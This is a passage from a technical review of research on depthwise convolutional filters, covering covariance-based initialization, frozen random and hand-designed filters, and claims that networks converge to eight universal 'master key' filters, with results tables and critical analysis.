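The experiments used two kinds of network with large depthwise filters. ConvMixer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into one position of a feature map, and alternates depthwise and 1×1 convolutions without changing the size of the map. ConvMixer-256/8 has 256 channels and eight depthwise layers. ConvNeXt is similar but shrinks the map in stages.

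For each layer, Trockman and colleagues compute the mean and covariance of the trained filters, then draw new filters from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. Apart from the mean, each new filter is a sum of the covariance's eigenvectors, each multiplied by an independent random number whose variance is the corresponding eigenvalue. Setting the mean to zero made little difference. All other weights, including the channel weights, start from their usual random values, so only the filters' mean and covariance come from the trained network.

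The table gives the accuracy (%) on CIFAR10 of ConvMixer-256/8 with 9×9 filters and 2×2 patches. The last row uses the formula explained below.

| Starting filters | Trainable, 20 epochs | Trainable, 200 epochs | Frozen, 20 epochs | Frozen, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random weights | 89.26 | 92.65 | 84.97 | 90.04 |
| Sampled, covariance of a 256-channel network | 89.70 | 92.53 | 88.18 | 91.34 |
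| Sampled, covariance of a 32-channel network | 90.22 | 92.85 | 89.67 | 92.00 |
| Exact copies of trained filters | 90.14 | 92.62 | 89.50 | 92.05 |
| Sampled, covariance from the formula | 90.85 | 93.21 | 90.56 | 93.00 |

Sampling a network's initial filters from a measured covariance gave it an advantage that had mostly disappeared after 200 epochs if the filters were trained, but lasted if they were frozen. Copying the trained filters exactly was not much better than sampling new ones, which suggests that most of their usefulness comes from their covariance. Maennel and colleagues had found the same for a small network pretrained on random labels.

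### Transfer across width, depth, patch size, filter size and dataset

Covariances from the 32-channel network worked better for the 256-channel network than covariances from another network of the same width. This is surprising because 32 filters are very few from which to estimate an 81×81 covariance matrix. The estimate has at most 31 nonzero eigenvalues, so filters sampled from it vary in at most 31 of 81 directions, and training can't add other directions if the filters are frozen. Trockman and colleagues do not explain the result. Perhaps a wide layer has more filters than it needs and leaves many of them close to their random starting values, which adds noise to the covariance.

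Layers in networks of different depths don't match one to one, so Trockman and colleagues interpolated linearly between the covariance matrices of neighbouring layers. A 32-layer ConvMixer did best with covariances from an 8-layer one, but even those from 2-layer and 4-layer networks helped.

Covariances also transferred between networks with different patch sizes. For a new network with 2×2 patches, covariances from a network with 1×1 patches worked better than those from a network with 2×2 patches. In the reverse direction, transferred covariances worked worse than those from a network with the same patch size, but still better than independent random weights. To transfer between filter sizes, Trockman and colleagues padded or clipped the covariance matrix and interpolated it to the new size. This helped for all filters larger than 3×3, especially when they were frozen.

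In the transfer most relevant to universality, covariances from ConvMixers trained on ImageNet gave CIFAR10 networks higher accuracy than covariances from CIFAR10 itself. Trockman and colleagues suggest that the best covariance for initializing a network may have little to do with that network.

But successful transfer does not prove that the two covariances are the same. The CIFAR10 networks evidently work with a wide range of covariances, since nearly every setting of the formula that Trockman and colleagues tried in a search with frozen filters beat independent random weights. They also saw finer structure in the ImageNet covariances, including a checkerboard pattern in later layers, which they think may come from larger patches. Every sampled network also inherits both eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so the experiments do not show whether the eigenvalues matter or only the eigenvectors.

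### A covariance matrix from a formula

Trockman and colleagues approximated each 81×81 covariance matrix by a simpler one, A ⊗ A, where A is a 9×9 matrix. The covariance of two weights is then the entry of A for their rows times the entry for their columns. Each eigenvector of A ⊗ A is a vertical pattern times a horizontal one. Filters sampled from these approximations did slightly better than filters sampled from the full matrices.

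The formula came from looking at pictures of the covariance matrices. The covariance of the weight at position p with every weight in the filter can be drawn as a k × k picture. In trained networks, this picture tends to have a bright spot at p and a dark spot at the centre of the filter, wherever p is. Weights near the centre also vary more.

Trockman and colleagues build all of this from one bell-shaped function, z = exp(−d²/(2σ)), where d is a distance in pixels and σ sets the width. Here z(p) is the function's value at the distance from p to the centre of the filter, and z(p − q) is its value at the distance between p and q.

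1. Start with z(p − q), the moving positive spot, so that nearby weights tend to have the same sign.
2. Subtract ½z(q), the fixed negative spot at the centre.
3. Multiply the result by z(p), a mask that favours the middle of the filter.
4. Average the result with its counterpart in which p and q trade places, because a covariance cannot depend on their order.

This gives

Cov(p, q) = ½[(z(p) + z(q)) · z(p − q) − z(p) · z(q)]

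The resulting matrix can assign a negative variance to some directions, which a valid covariance matrix cannot do, so the sampling procedure replaces it with the nearest valid one.

Suppose z is 0.5 at a distance of one pixel, and therefore 0.0625 at two. In the middle row of a large filter, the centre weight then has a variance of 0.5 and each of its two neighbours 0.375. The centre has a covariance of 0.125 with each neighbour. The two neighbours have a covariance of −0.094 with each other, so their signs tend to be opposite. The eigenvectors of these three weights are approximately (1, 2.5, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −0.8, 1), with variances of 0.60, 0.47 and 0.18. They closely resemble the flat, slope and bump patterns, and the smoother patterns have larger variances.

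The formula depends only on distances, so its covariance has all eight symmetries of the square. For a small filter, these symmetries determine most of the eigenvectors, and σ alone determines everything else, including the eigenvalues.

σ increases with depth to make the filters more diffuse in later layers. It follows σ₀ + vt + ½at², where t runs from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last and σ₀, v and a are constants. In one of the two ImageNet settings, σ rises from 0.15 to 0.90, so the centre weight has about 14 times the variance of an adjacent weight in the first layer but only 1.2 times in the last.

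Trockman and colleagues call their method learning-free, and sampling from the formula requires no trained network. But they based its form on trained filters and chose the three constants by training many small test networks. The formula therefore summarizes what trained filters have in common without explaining why they share it. Maennel and colleagues' proof partly explains this for the first layer.

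### Results on ImageNet

The table shows accuracy (%) after 50 epochs of training on ImageNet. "Standard" means independent random weights, and the formula columns show the better of the two settings.

| Network | Standard, trainable | Formula, trainable | Standard, frozen | Formula, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer-512/12 | 67.03 | 67.41 | 60.47 | 64.43 |
| ConvMixer-1024/12 | 73.55 | 73.75 | 68.96 | 71.48 |
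| ConvMixer-1024/32 | 72.18 | 74.98 | 64.94 | 73.12 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 75.99 | 77.11 | 64.17 | 75.21 |
| ConvNeXt-Atto | 69.96 | 68.06 | 51.43 | 64.52 |

In ConvMixer-1024/32, filters sampled from the formula and never trained scored 73.1 percent, compared with 72.2 percent for filters trained from a standard initialization. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, the untrained filters scored slightly lower than the trained ones, at 75.2 percent compared with 76.0. Trockman and colleagues conclude that the formula captures filter structure so well that training the filters is hardly necessary.

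That conclusion is a little too strong for ConvMixer-1024/32, because its standard version trained poorly and did worse than the 24-layer version, which reached 74.19 percent. In both ConvMixer-1024/32 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, the frozen filters are 1.9 points behind the best trained filters in the same network.

When filters are trainable, the formula's main benefit over standard initialization is faster training. On CIFAR10, a 16-layer ConvMixer reached 90 percent accuracy in about half as many epochs with the formula. The accuracy advantage shrinks with longer training, and after 150 epochs the formula raised accuracy from 79.74 to 79.81 percent in ConvNeXt-Tiny and from 80.11 to 80.28 percent in the larger ConvMixer-1536/24.

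In the ImageNet runs, most of the benefit of trained filters came from their covariance. With frozen filters, ConvMixer-512/24 reached 62.50 percent from independent random weights, 67.91 percent from the covariance of trained filters and 68.66 percent from exact copies, so the covariance provided 88 percent of the improvement. For ConvNeXt-Atto, the three figures were 51.43, 66.71 and 67.29 percent, and the covariance provided 96 percent of the improvement.

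### Failures with 3×3 filters and ConvNeXt-Atto

The formula did not help with 3×3 filters. In ConvMixer-256/8 on CIFAR10, it lowered accuracy after 200 epochs from 93.08 to 92.84 percent with trainable filters and from 92.38 to 92.09 percent with frozen ones. Trockman and colleagues believe that such small filters have a fundamentally different structure. Covariances measured in trained 3×3 networks still helped in some cases, so trained 3×3 filters have useful structure that the formula does not capture. With 1×1 patches and frozen filters, the measured covariances raised accuracy after 50 epochs from 90.97 to 91.87 percent, while the formula lowered it to 90.73.

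The distance between p and q may contribute, because it wraps around the edges of the filter as if the left and right sides touched. This hardly matters in a large filter, but in a 3×3 filter it makes the left and right columns neighbours. In the example with z = 0.5, wrapping changes their covariance from −0.094 to 0.125 and lowers the variance of the slope pattern from 0.47 to 0.25. The formula therefore suppresses edge filters, which are among the strongest patterns in trained 3×3 networks.

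ConvNeXt-Atto, a small 12-layer network, lost almost two percentage points of accuracy when its filters started from the formula and then trained for 50 epochs. Trockman and colleagues note that the method helps deep networks most and that they tuned its constants on a network with different patch and filter sizes. Poor tuning cannot fully explain the loss, because starting from the covariance of the network's own trained filters, which needs no tuning, also reduced accuracy, from 69.96 to 68.83 percent. Exact copies of the filters reduced it further, to 68.01 percent. After 10 epochs, both the formula (with its best setting) and the network's own covariance had been ahead of the standard start. A start that helps early in training can apparently reduce accuracy later, although the ImageNet figures come without a measure of variation between runs.

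### Random frozen filters in every layer

Trockman and colleagues took the idea of freezing filters from an early manuscript of Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*. Cazenavette's group trained ResNets and ConvMixers with either all the spatial filters or the channel weights frozen at their random starting values. On CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet, networks with frozen spatial filters performed nearly as well as fully trained ones, but networks with frozen channel weights did much worse.

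The ResNets in this experiment applied nine random 3×3 filters to each input channel, followed by a 1×1 convolution. If there is no nonlinearity between these two steps, the 1×1 convolution can almost certainly combine the nine filters into any 3×3 filter for each pair of input and output channels. The network can then compute everything an ordinary ResNet can, which makes the ResNet result less surprising. ConvMixer is a harder test because each channel has only one 8×8 filter.

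Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, explain how one random filter per channel can be enough. They observe that the channels of a layer are highly redundant. Suppose D channels are all mixtures of k underlying maps. An output channel is a weighted sum of D filtered channels, so each underlying map passes through a weighted sum of the D random filters. To give every map any desired f × f filter, the network needs f² adjustable weights per map, which requires

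D ≥ k · f²

With 512 channels, this allows 56 underlying maps for 3×3 filters but only 6 for 9×9 filters. Random filters should therefore work better in wider networks and with smaller filters. The derivation leaves out nonlinear steps, normalization and skip connections, and it covers only what a network can represent.

Experiments agree with both predictions. Cazenavette and colleagues found that the accuracy gap in their ResNets disappeared as they added channels. When Gavrikov and Keuper gave a ResNet-18 variant more frozen filters to combine, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 37.85 percent in the original design to 61.28 percent with an added 1×1 convolution after each spatial one, and to 72.46 percent with 64 times as many filters. The ordinary trained network reached 72.60 percent.

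For large filters, Gavrikov and Keuper found that the gap arises because trained filters vary mostly near the centre and have nearly constant outer weights, whereas independent random weights vary equally everywhere. Typical sums of random filters also vary equally everywhere, so producing a sharp central pattern requires combining many filters whose outer weights cancel. The mask in Trockman and colleagues' formula concentrates the variation near the centre from the start.

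Cazenavette and colleagues found that accuracy dropped considerably when they used the same nine frozen random filters for every input channel, and dropped further with box filters, which average a neighbourhood. With identity filters, which leave the image unchanged, the network failed because it could not compare positions. Zheng and colleagues, however, report good results with filters that, like identity filters, have a single nonzero weight, but at a random position. These filters look nothing like trained ones. They only shift a channel, and the channel weights then combine the shifted copies.

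The drop with nine shared filters is hard to explain only by what a network can represent, since nine random 3×3 filters span the same space whether or not the channels share them. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute the drop to narrower coverage of spatial frequencies. It could also occur because gradient descent has more trouble finding good combinations when all channels depend on the same badly chosen set.

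### Frozen filters chosen by hand

Fixed filters can also be designed by hand. In 2020, *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* combined fixed wavelet filters with learned 1×1 convolutions and matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) replaced the spatial convolutions of ResNet18 with 16 fixed 3×3 edge filters, reused in every layer. The resulting network, PFNet18, has 1.46 million parameters, compared with 11.23 million for ResNet18. It was more accurate than ResNet18 on three of six datasets, including Flowers102 (80.66 against 73.40 percent), and less accurate on the others, including CIFAR10 (92.15 against 94.33 percent).

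Flowers102, with 2,040 training images of 102 kinds of flower, also served for a comparison of different filters in PFNet18.

| The 16 filters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Edge filters, frozen | 80.66 |
| Edge filters, trainable | 80.11 |
| Random filters, frozen | 73.98 |
| Random filters, trainable | 74.54 |

Choosing edge filters instead of random ones raised accuracy by 6.7 points, while training the random filters raised it by only about half a point. Training could have turned the random filters into edge filters, but it did not reach that better solution with so few images, though it might have with more.

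The weights of each edge filter add up to zero, so the set excludes the flat pattern, which is the strongest one in the VGG filters that Frija-Altarac and Toews measured. PFNet18 can do without it partly because its skip connections carry unfiltered information past the spatial filters. Blurring the feature maps before three of these connections downsampled them raised accuracy on Flowers102 by 8.3 points, a larger effect than that of the choice of edge filters.

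In *ExplainFix*, Gaudio, Faloutsos and colleagues (2023) froze the spatial filters of networks for chest X-rays and microscope images. One of their methods, which resembles covariance transfer, computes one set of principal components from all the filters of a pretrained network, measures the distribution of strengths along each component in every layer, and samples new filters from these distributions. It assumes that layers share eigenvectors but differ in eigenvalues, as Guth and Ménard observed in VGG. On the microscope images, frozen random blends of several patterns generally matched or beat trained filters, while box filters and single cosine patterns did worse. Ordinary random filters were also among the successful ones, which suggests that variety among the filters mattered more than resemblance to trained ones.

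### Does a network need structured filters?

If channel weights can make up for random filters, networks may share spatial patterns because these are easy to learn, not because image recognition requires them. Results from deep VGG networks with a frozen random first layer also suggested this. The strength of the argument depends on filter size, as the CIFAR10 results of Trockman and colleagues show. The table gives the accuracy (%) of ConvMixer-256/8 after 200 epochs.

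| Filter size | Random, frozen | Formula, frozen | Random start, trained | Formula start, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 92.38 | 92.09 | 93.08 | 92.84 |
| 7×7 | 90.70 | 92.83 | 92.86 | 93.40 |
| 9×9 | 90.04 | 93.00 | 92.65 | 93.21 |
| 15×15 | 87.64 | 93.02 | 91.79 | 92.94 |

Freezing random 3×3 filters lowers accuracy by less than a point, so their learned structure matters little in this network. The drop grows to 4.2 points for 15×15 filters. This fits the condition of Zheng and colleagues, since a 15×15 filter has 225 weights and 256 channels leave room for just one underlying map. Sampling the frozen filters from the formula, with no training on images, more than recovers the drop. At a practical width, then, large filters need some structure, but it can be generic.

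The last row also supports the explanation based on ease of learning. Filters trained for 200 epochs from a random start ended up 1.2 points behind filters set by the formula and never trained. Gradient descent could have produced filters like the formula's, but did not do so in those 200 epochs. A network may therefore benefit from structure that training only partly develops.

A network that reaches good accuracy with random frozen filters may still use structured filters, because training can adjust the channel weights that combine the random filters into weighted sums. Gavrikov and Keuper found that these combined filters became less random and more like ordinary trained filters as the number of available filters grew, although large combined filters never became as sharp. This is evidence that gradient descent favours such filters even when it cannot change the spatial weights, but it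 does not show that other filters would perform worse.

### Extending the method to other layers

Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, applied the same approach to transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different positions in an image. They found simple relations between the weight matrices of trained attention layers and set the initial weights of new networks to follow them, which raised accuracy by more than 5 percent on CIFAR10 and 4 percent on ImageNet.

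Layers that mix channels have been harder to imitate. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) studies layers that process all the channels at one position and finds statistical structure in their trained weights, but so far its experiments support only one change, to the mean of the first weight matrix. One obstacle is that a particular hidden channel has no fixed counterpart in other networks, so a formula cannot refer to it as it can to the centre of a filter.

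## Eight filters said to recur across depthwise networks

Zahra Babaiee, Peyman Kiasari, Daniela Rus and Radu Grosu, of the Vienna University of Technology and MIT, claim that depthwise networks learn the same individual filters. This is a stronger claim than that networks share the covariance of their spatial filters, which they can do with no filters in common. In three papers from 2024 and 2025, they narrowed the shared set from ten kinds of pattern to eight specific 7×7 filters. They have good evidence that these eight can replace thousands of trained filters, but much less evidence that networks learn them whatever the data or task.

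### Ten clusters of trained filters

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues collected more than a million 5×5 filters and more than a million 7×7 filters for *Unveiling the Unseen* (2024), all from depthwise networks trained on ImageNet or a larger version of it. They subtracted each filter's mean and scaled the filter to length 1. For each size, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to reduce every filter to a single number between 0 and 1. Decoding 500 evenly spaced numbers gave a strip of pictures in which each shape merges into the next, and the researchers divided this strip by eye into ten kinds of pattern. These include spots with a surround of the opposite sign, patterns that resemble edges or bars, and crosses.

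A 7×7 filter counted as classified if its cosine similarity to one of 10,000 decoded pictures was above 0.7. This was true of 97 percent of filters in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny (a small version of ConvNeXt's successor), 81 percent in HorNet Tiny, which also multiplies feature maps with one another, and 57 percent in a ConvMixer. Two unrelated 7×7 filters typically have a similarity of about 0.14, so chance cannot explain these figures. But at a similarity of 0.7, the matching picture accounts for only about half of a filter's squared weights, so two filters in the same cluster can differ considerably.

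The filters of ordinary convolutions in VGG and ResNet showed no visible pattern, although VGG's spatial eigenvectors are orderly. The filters may lack a pattern because an ordinary layer adds up the results of hundreds of them for each output, so no single filter needs a recognizable shape.

### General and specific layers

The clusters appeared at every depth, which seems to conflict with the accepted view that filters become more specialized toward the output. Much of the evidence for that view came from Yosinski and colleagues, who randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes in half and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes. As a control, they did the same with layers from a network already trained on that half.

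The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, but transferring four or more clearly reduced accuracy. The control networks also lost accuracy, especially when cut after the fourth or fifth layer. Yosinski's group concluded that neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and that new upper layers cannot always relearn this adaptation. With six or seven layers transferred, the control networks recovered nearly all their accuracy, so most of the remaining loss came from specialization. The loss also grew as the tasks became less similar. By the last transferred layer, it was 8 percent for random halves and 25 percent when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones.

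*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some sets of filters suit visual data in general, and that depthwise filters tend to converge to them regardless of dataset, task or architecture. To test this, the group repeated the man-made and natural split with ConvNeXt Tiny, but transferred only the depthwise filters and trained everything else from scratch. Accuracy on the natural classes was 86.9 percent with or without the transferred filters, even when the transfer included every depthwise layer. It was still 86.2 percent after they shuffled the filters across layers, and 86.9 percent when they repeated the filters of the first three layers through the rest of the network.

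### Transfers between datasets and architectures

Babaiee and colleagues also trained a small ConvNeXt called Femto on each of six datasets. They then copied each trained network's depthwise filters into six new networks, froze them, and trained one new network on each dataset. The table gives the new networks' accuracy (%). Rows show the dataset the new network was trained on, and columns show the dataset its filters came from, with the largest dataset first. Sketch contains hand-drawn pictures of objects, and Pets contains images of cat and dog breeds.

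| New network's dataset | Normal training | ImageNet | Food | Sketch | CIFAR10 | STL-10 | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 81.8 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| Sketch | 66.6 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 61.6 | 61.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| STL-10 | 80.4 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
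| Pets | 36.3 | 56.0 | 61.9 | 63.9 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 52.4 | 45.2 |
| Flowers | 66.0 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

The subject of the source images hardly matters. The best filters for recognizing pets came from hand-drawn sketches. Guth and Ménard used only photographs, so this result also extends the evidence to another kind of image.

The size of the source dataset matters. Networks score eight or nine points lower on Food with filters from Pets or Flowers than with filters from Food itself. Babaiee's group interpret this as a sign that more varied training data make filters more general. That is plausible, but it also means that networks do not learn the same filters regardless of the dataset. A network trained on the 3,680 images in Pets evidently does not fully reach the general filters.

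Filters also transferred between architectures. A ConvNeXt Femto with frozen ImageNet filters from HorNet Tiny reached 60.3 percent on Pets, compared with 56.0 percent for filters from another Femto and 67.0 percent for filters from ConvNeXt Tiny. It reached 55.5 percent when both the architecture and the dataset differed, with filters from a HorNet Tiny trained on Food.

These transfers could work even if the source and target networks shared only the statistics of their filters, not the individual filters. Trockman and colleagues had found that, in a small ConvNeXt, frozen random filters with the right covariance worked nearly as well as exact copies of trained filters. The good results after shuffling suggest that it matters little which filter goes where.

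### Separating spatial weights from channel weights

Yosinski's group transferred whole layers, whose parameters are mostly channel weights. Babaiee's group transferred only the spatial filters and let the new network learn its own channel weights at every depth. Both results could be right if spatial patterns are general and the specialization is in the channel weights, which Guth and Ménard's comparison of true and random labels also suggests.

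Babaiee and colleagues transferred the channel weights (the 1×1 convolutions) and retrained the spatial filters, but the result does not settle whether channel weights are specialized to a dataset. On Food, freezing channel weights from an earlier network trained on the same dataset reduced accuracy from the 87.6 percent of normal training to 63.6 percent. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell from 96.9 to 87.7 percent. (The group write that accuracy always fell, but their own figures for Pets show a rise from 36.3 to 43.6 percent.) Accuracy with channel weights from a different dataset was at most 12 points lower than with the dataset's own. The main problem was therefore freezing the weights at all, probably because of the mutual adaptation that Yosinski's group had described, and this hides any specialization.

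Separating the two kinds of weight is also only part of the explanation. When Babaiee's group transferred all 49 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, including the channel weights, from man-made to natural classes, the network kept 92.5 percent of its original accuracy. The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, close to the level of the 2014 network. Larger networks may learn features that suit more tasks, or their last layer may simply receive more features.

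### The search for eight filters

*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) addresses individual filters more directly by replacing them in trained networks without retraining. For a trained filter y and a candidate x, the replacement is a·x + b, where a scales the candidate and b is a number added to all 49 weights. If x has mean zero and length 1, the best a is the inner product of x and y, and the best b is the mean of y. Each trained filter gets the candidate that fits it most closely.

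The candidates came from an autoencoder like the earlier one, again with a single number as its code.

1. Decode 50 evenly spaced codes to get 50 candidate filters.
2. Replace all the depthwise filters of ConvNeXtV2 Tiny and measure its accuracy on ImageNet with each candidate left out in turn.
3. Remove the candidate whose absence does the least harm, and repeat. Accuracy stays fairly stable until about ten candidates remain and drops sharply below about eight.
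4. Take the ten best, decode four more codes near each of them, and search again. This search ended with the final eight.

A separate search on the smaller ConvNeXtV2 Pico found a similar set. The table shows ImageNet accuracy (%) after replacing the original filters with the eight from ConvNeXtV2 Tiny or with other candidates.

| Network | Filters replaced | Original | 50 even samples | 25 even samples | 10 even samples | Selected 8 | Random 8 |
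|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 23.4 | 73.1 | 0.11 |
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 1.0 | 76.7 | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 2.0 | 82.8 | 0.09 |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 0.96 |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 70.5 | 78.1 | 1.0 |

ConvNeXtV2 Huge loses only 3.5 points when eight shapes replace nearly 50,000 filters, which is the group's most impressive result. HorNet Tiny loses 6.3 points with filters selected on a different architecture.

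The random filters are a weak control. The best of eight random candidates typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to a given trained filter, so replacing the trained filter with it destroys nearly all of the filter's shape. Failure was almost certain, so it does not show that only these eight filters would work.

The failure of ten evenly spaced samples is more informative, because these candidates do look like trained filters. Babaiee's group attribute it to the even sampling, which does not account for how often a network uses each pattern. If the ten samples miss a common pattern, thousands of filters get a poor substitute, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Slightly wrong filters may be especially harmful in ConvNeXtV2 because many of its filters consist mainly of one strong pixel, and a filter with that pixel in the wrong place barely resembles the original.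 HorNet Tiny still reached 66.3 percent with ten even samples, so it presumably relies less on the patterns they left out. That would be a real difference between the architectures, which is also suggested by HorNet doing better with 25 even samples than with the selected eight filters.

### What the eight filters look like

In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) matched each of the 6,624 filters in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny to the closest of eight idealized filters. The table combines their counts with the published weights. All eight filters have length 1, so the square of a weight is its share of the total.

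| Filter | Shape | Share of the strongest pixel | Filters matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | One strong pixel directly below, right of, above or left of the centre, and a weaker centre of opposite sign | 72 to 88% | 674 |
| 5 | Broad slope from left to right | 29% | 154 |
| 6 | Broad slope from top to bottom | 46% | 705 |
| 7 | One strong pixel at the centre | 96% | 915 |
| 8 | Strong centre with four weaker neighbours of the same sign | 85% | 4,176 |

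Filters 7 and 8 account for 77 percent of the network's filters and are very similar (cosine similarity of about 0.91). So for most channels, the claim that filters converge to a universal set means only that the filter has a strong centre.

Filters 1 to 4 mostly shift a channel by one pixel. They are close to the filters Zheng and colleagues used, which have a single nonzero weight.

### What the scale and offset permit

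The phrase "eight filters" also understates the variety that the formula a·x + b allows. For example, if x is the three-pixel pattern (−1, 2, −1) and a is 1, setting b to 0 gives a filter that compares the middle pixel with its neighbours. Setting b to 1 gives (0, 3, 0), which only scales the image, and setting b to 2 gives (1, 4, 1), which blurs it. All three count as the same pattern. A negative a also reverses the pattern's sign.

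Adding an offset b to every weight in a 7×7 filter adds b times the sum of the 49 pixels it covers to the output. Across the image, these sums form a strongly blurred copy of the channel, so every candidate filter includes an adjustable flat pattern. Lindeberg and colleagues regard the scale and offset as inessential because later weights and biases can compensate for them. This is roughly true of the scale, though not exactly, because ConvNeXt normalizes across channels before the next weights. It is not true of the offset in general, because an ordinary bias adds the same number at every position, while the blurred copy varies across the image.

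The formula still restricts each filter to one of eight shapes and two adjustable numbers, instead of 49. Together, the replaced filters vary in at most nine of 49 directions, one for each shape and one for the flat pattern. The replacement experiment is therefore strong evidence that a few directions account for most of what ConvNeXtV2's filters do.

### Training with the eight filters frozen

Babaiee and colleagues then trained new networks with the eight shapes frozen and only the offset b trainable. The table gives accuracy (%) on ImageNet. The pretrained versions of ConvNeXtV2 were first trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

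| Network | Trainable filters | Trainable filters, pretrained | Eight frozen shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Pico | 79.7 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 82.5 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 Base | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2 Large | 84.5 | 85.8 | 85.4 |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.3 | – | 81.8 |

The differences are small, and the group ran each network only once. On small datasets, the frozen shapes had a large advantage. With them, ConvNeXt Femto reached 66.4 percent on Pets, compared with 36.3 percent for normal training and 56.0 percent for filters transferred from ImageNet. On Flowers, the frozen shapes scored 77.7 percent, normal training 66.0 percent and transferred filters 73.2 percent. The advantage disappeared on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images. There the frozen shapes scored 96.3 percent and normal training 96.9 percent.

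These experiments show that the eight shapes are sufficient, but not that networks converge to them. Many other frozen filters are also sufficient or nearly so, including those that Trockman and colleagues sampled from a formula. Babaiee's group did not train ConvNeXtV2 with frozen shifts or with a different set of eight smooth filters, so the choice of these eight may matter little once the channel weights can adapt. The results on Pets and Flowers count against convergence, because if normal training on those datasets had produced the eight filters, freezing them from the start probably would not have helped so much.

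### Gaussian derivatives and scale-space theory

The group describe their filters as Gaussians, differences of Gaussians and Gaussian derivatives. A two-dimensional Gaussian is a round, bell-shaped spot,

g(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²))

where σ sets the width. As a filter, it blurs an image. Its derivative in the x direction is −(x/σ²)·g(x, y), which is positive on the left, zero in the middle and negative on the right. It responds to vertical edges, and σ determines how coarse those edges are. Subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one gives a spot with a surround of opposite sign.

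Scale-space theory studies images at every level of blur. Its requirements, such as treating all directions alike and never creating new structure by blurring, lead to Gaussians and their derivatives as the right filters for the first stage of a visual system. Neuroscientists have used the same functions to describe how cells in the retina and visual cortex respond to light. If trained filters had this form in every layer, the theory would also describe layers beyond the first stage, which is all its derivation covers.

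Lindeberg and colleagues tested how well the form fits the eight filters. Their best-performing models have widths between about 0.5 and 1.1 pixels, so narrow that they had to use a version of the Gaussian designed for a pixel grid. They modelled Filters 1 to 6 as this Gaussian followed by a difference between two pixels, which are adjacent for Filters 1 to 4 and on either side of the centre for Filters 5 and 6. They modelled Filter 7 as a sharpening filter and Filter 8 as the Gaussian alone.

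Filter 8 fits well. With σ = 0.61, the model gives each of the four nearest neighbours 18 percent of the centre's weight, compared with about 20 percent in the learned filter once the offset is removed. Filter 2 fits less well. It responds to a vertical brightness gradient 29 percent as strongly as to a horizontal one, whereas a pure horizontal derivative would not respond to a vertical gradient at all.

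Filter 7 is labelled a "difference of Gaussians" partly because of the normalization. Subtracting the mean from a filter with one nonzero pixel gives every other pixel a weight of −0.02. In Filter 7, the four pixels next to the centre have weights between −0.01 and −0.07, so most of its negative surround would be there even if the original filter had none. A Gaussian with a width of half a pixel is little more than a single pixel, and its derivative is little more than a difference between two neighbours. The good fit is consistent with scale-space theory, but simpler descriptions would fit almost as well.

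Replacing the filters of ConvNeXtV2 Tiny with the eight idealized filters, without retraining, gave an accuracy of 65.7 percent, 11 points lower than with the eight learned filters. So the details that the formulas leave out affect accuracy when the network's other weights are already fixed. The gap nearly closed when the network was trained with the filters frozen. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 82.79 percent with trainable filters, 82.70 percent with the eight learned filters and 82.55 percent with the eight idealized ones. Letting training adjust the widths of the idealized filters raised their accuracy only to 82.61 percent.

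This test was easier than it may sound because the frozen networks began with information about where an ordinary network puts each kind of filter. Lindeberg's group chose each channel's shape by looking at a trained network, and started all other weights from pretrained values.

### Datasets, tasks and random labels

Babaiee's group write that depthwise layers gravitate toward the eight filters "regardless of task or architecture". The evidence is stronger for architecture than for task, since the eight filters worked in HorNet. But ConvNeXtV2 and HorNet both use 7×7 filters and recent training methods. The replacement test also did not include the ConvMixer from the first study, whose filters were the hardest to classify.

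There is less evidence that the filters recur across datasets. The million filters in the original clusters came from ImageNet networks, and the replacement test used only ImageNet classifiers. The experiments on Pets and Flowers put the eight filters into new networks but did not examine which filters those networks learn on their own. The group already had networks trained on Food and Sketch, and replacing their filters would be a direct test.

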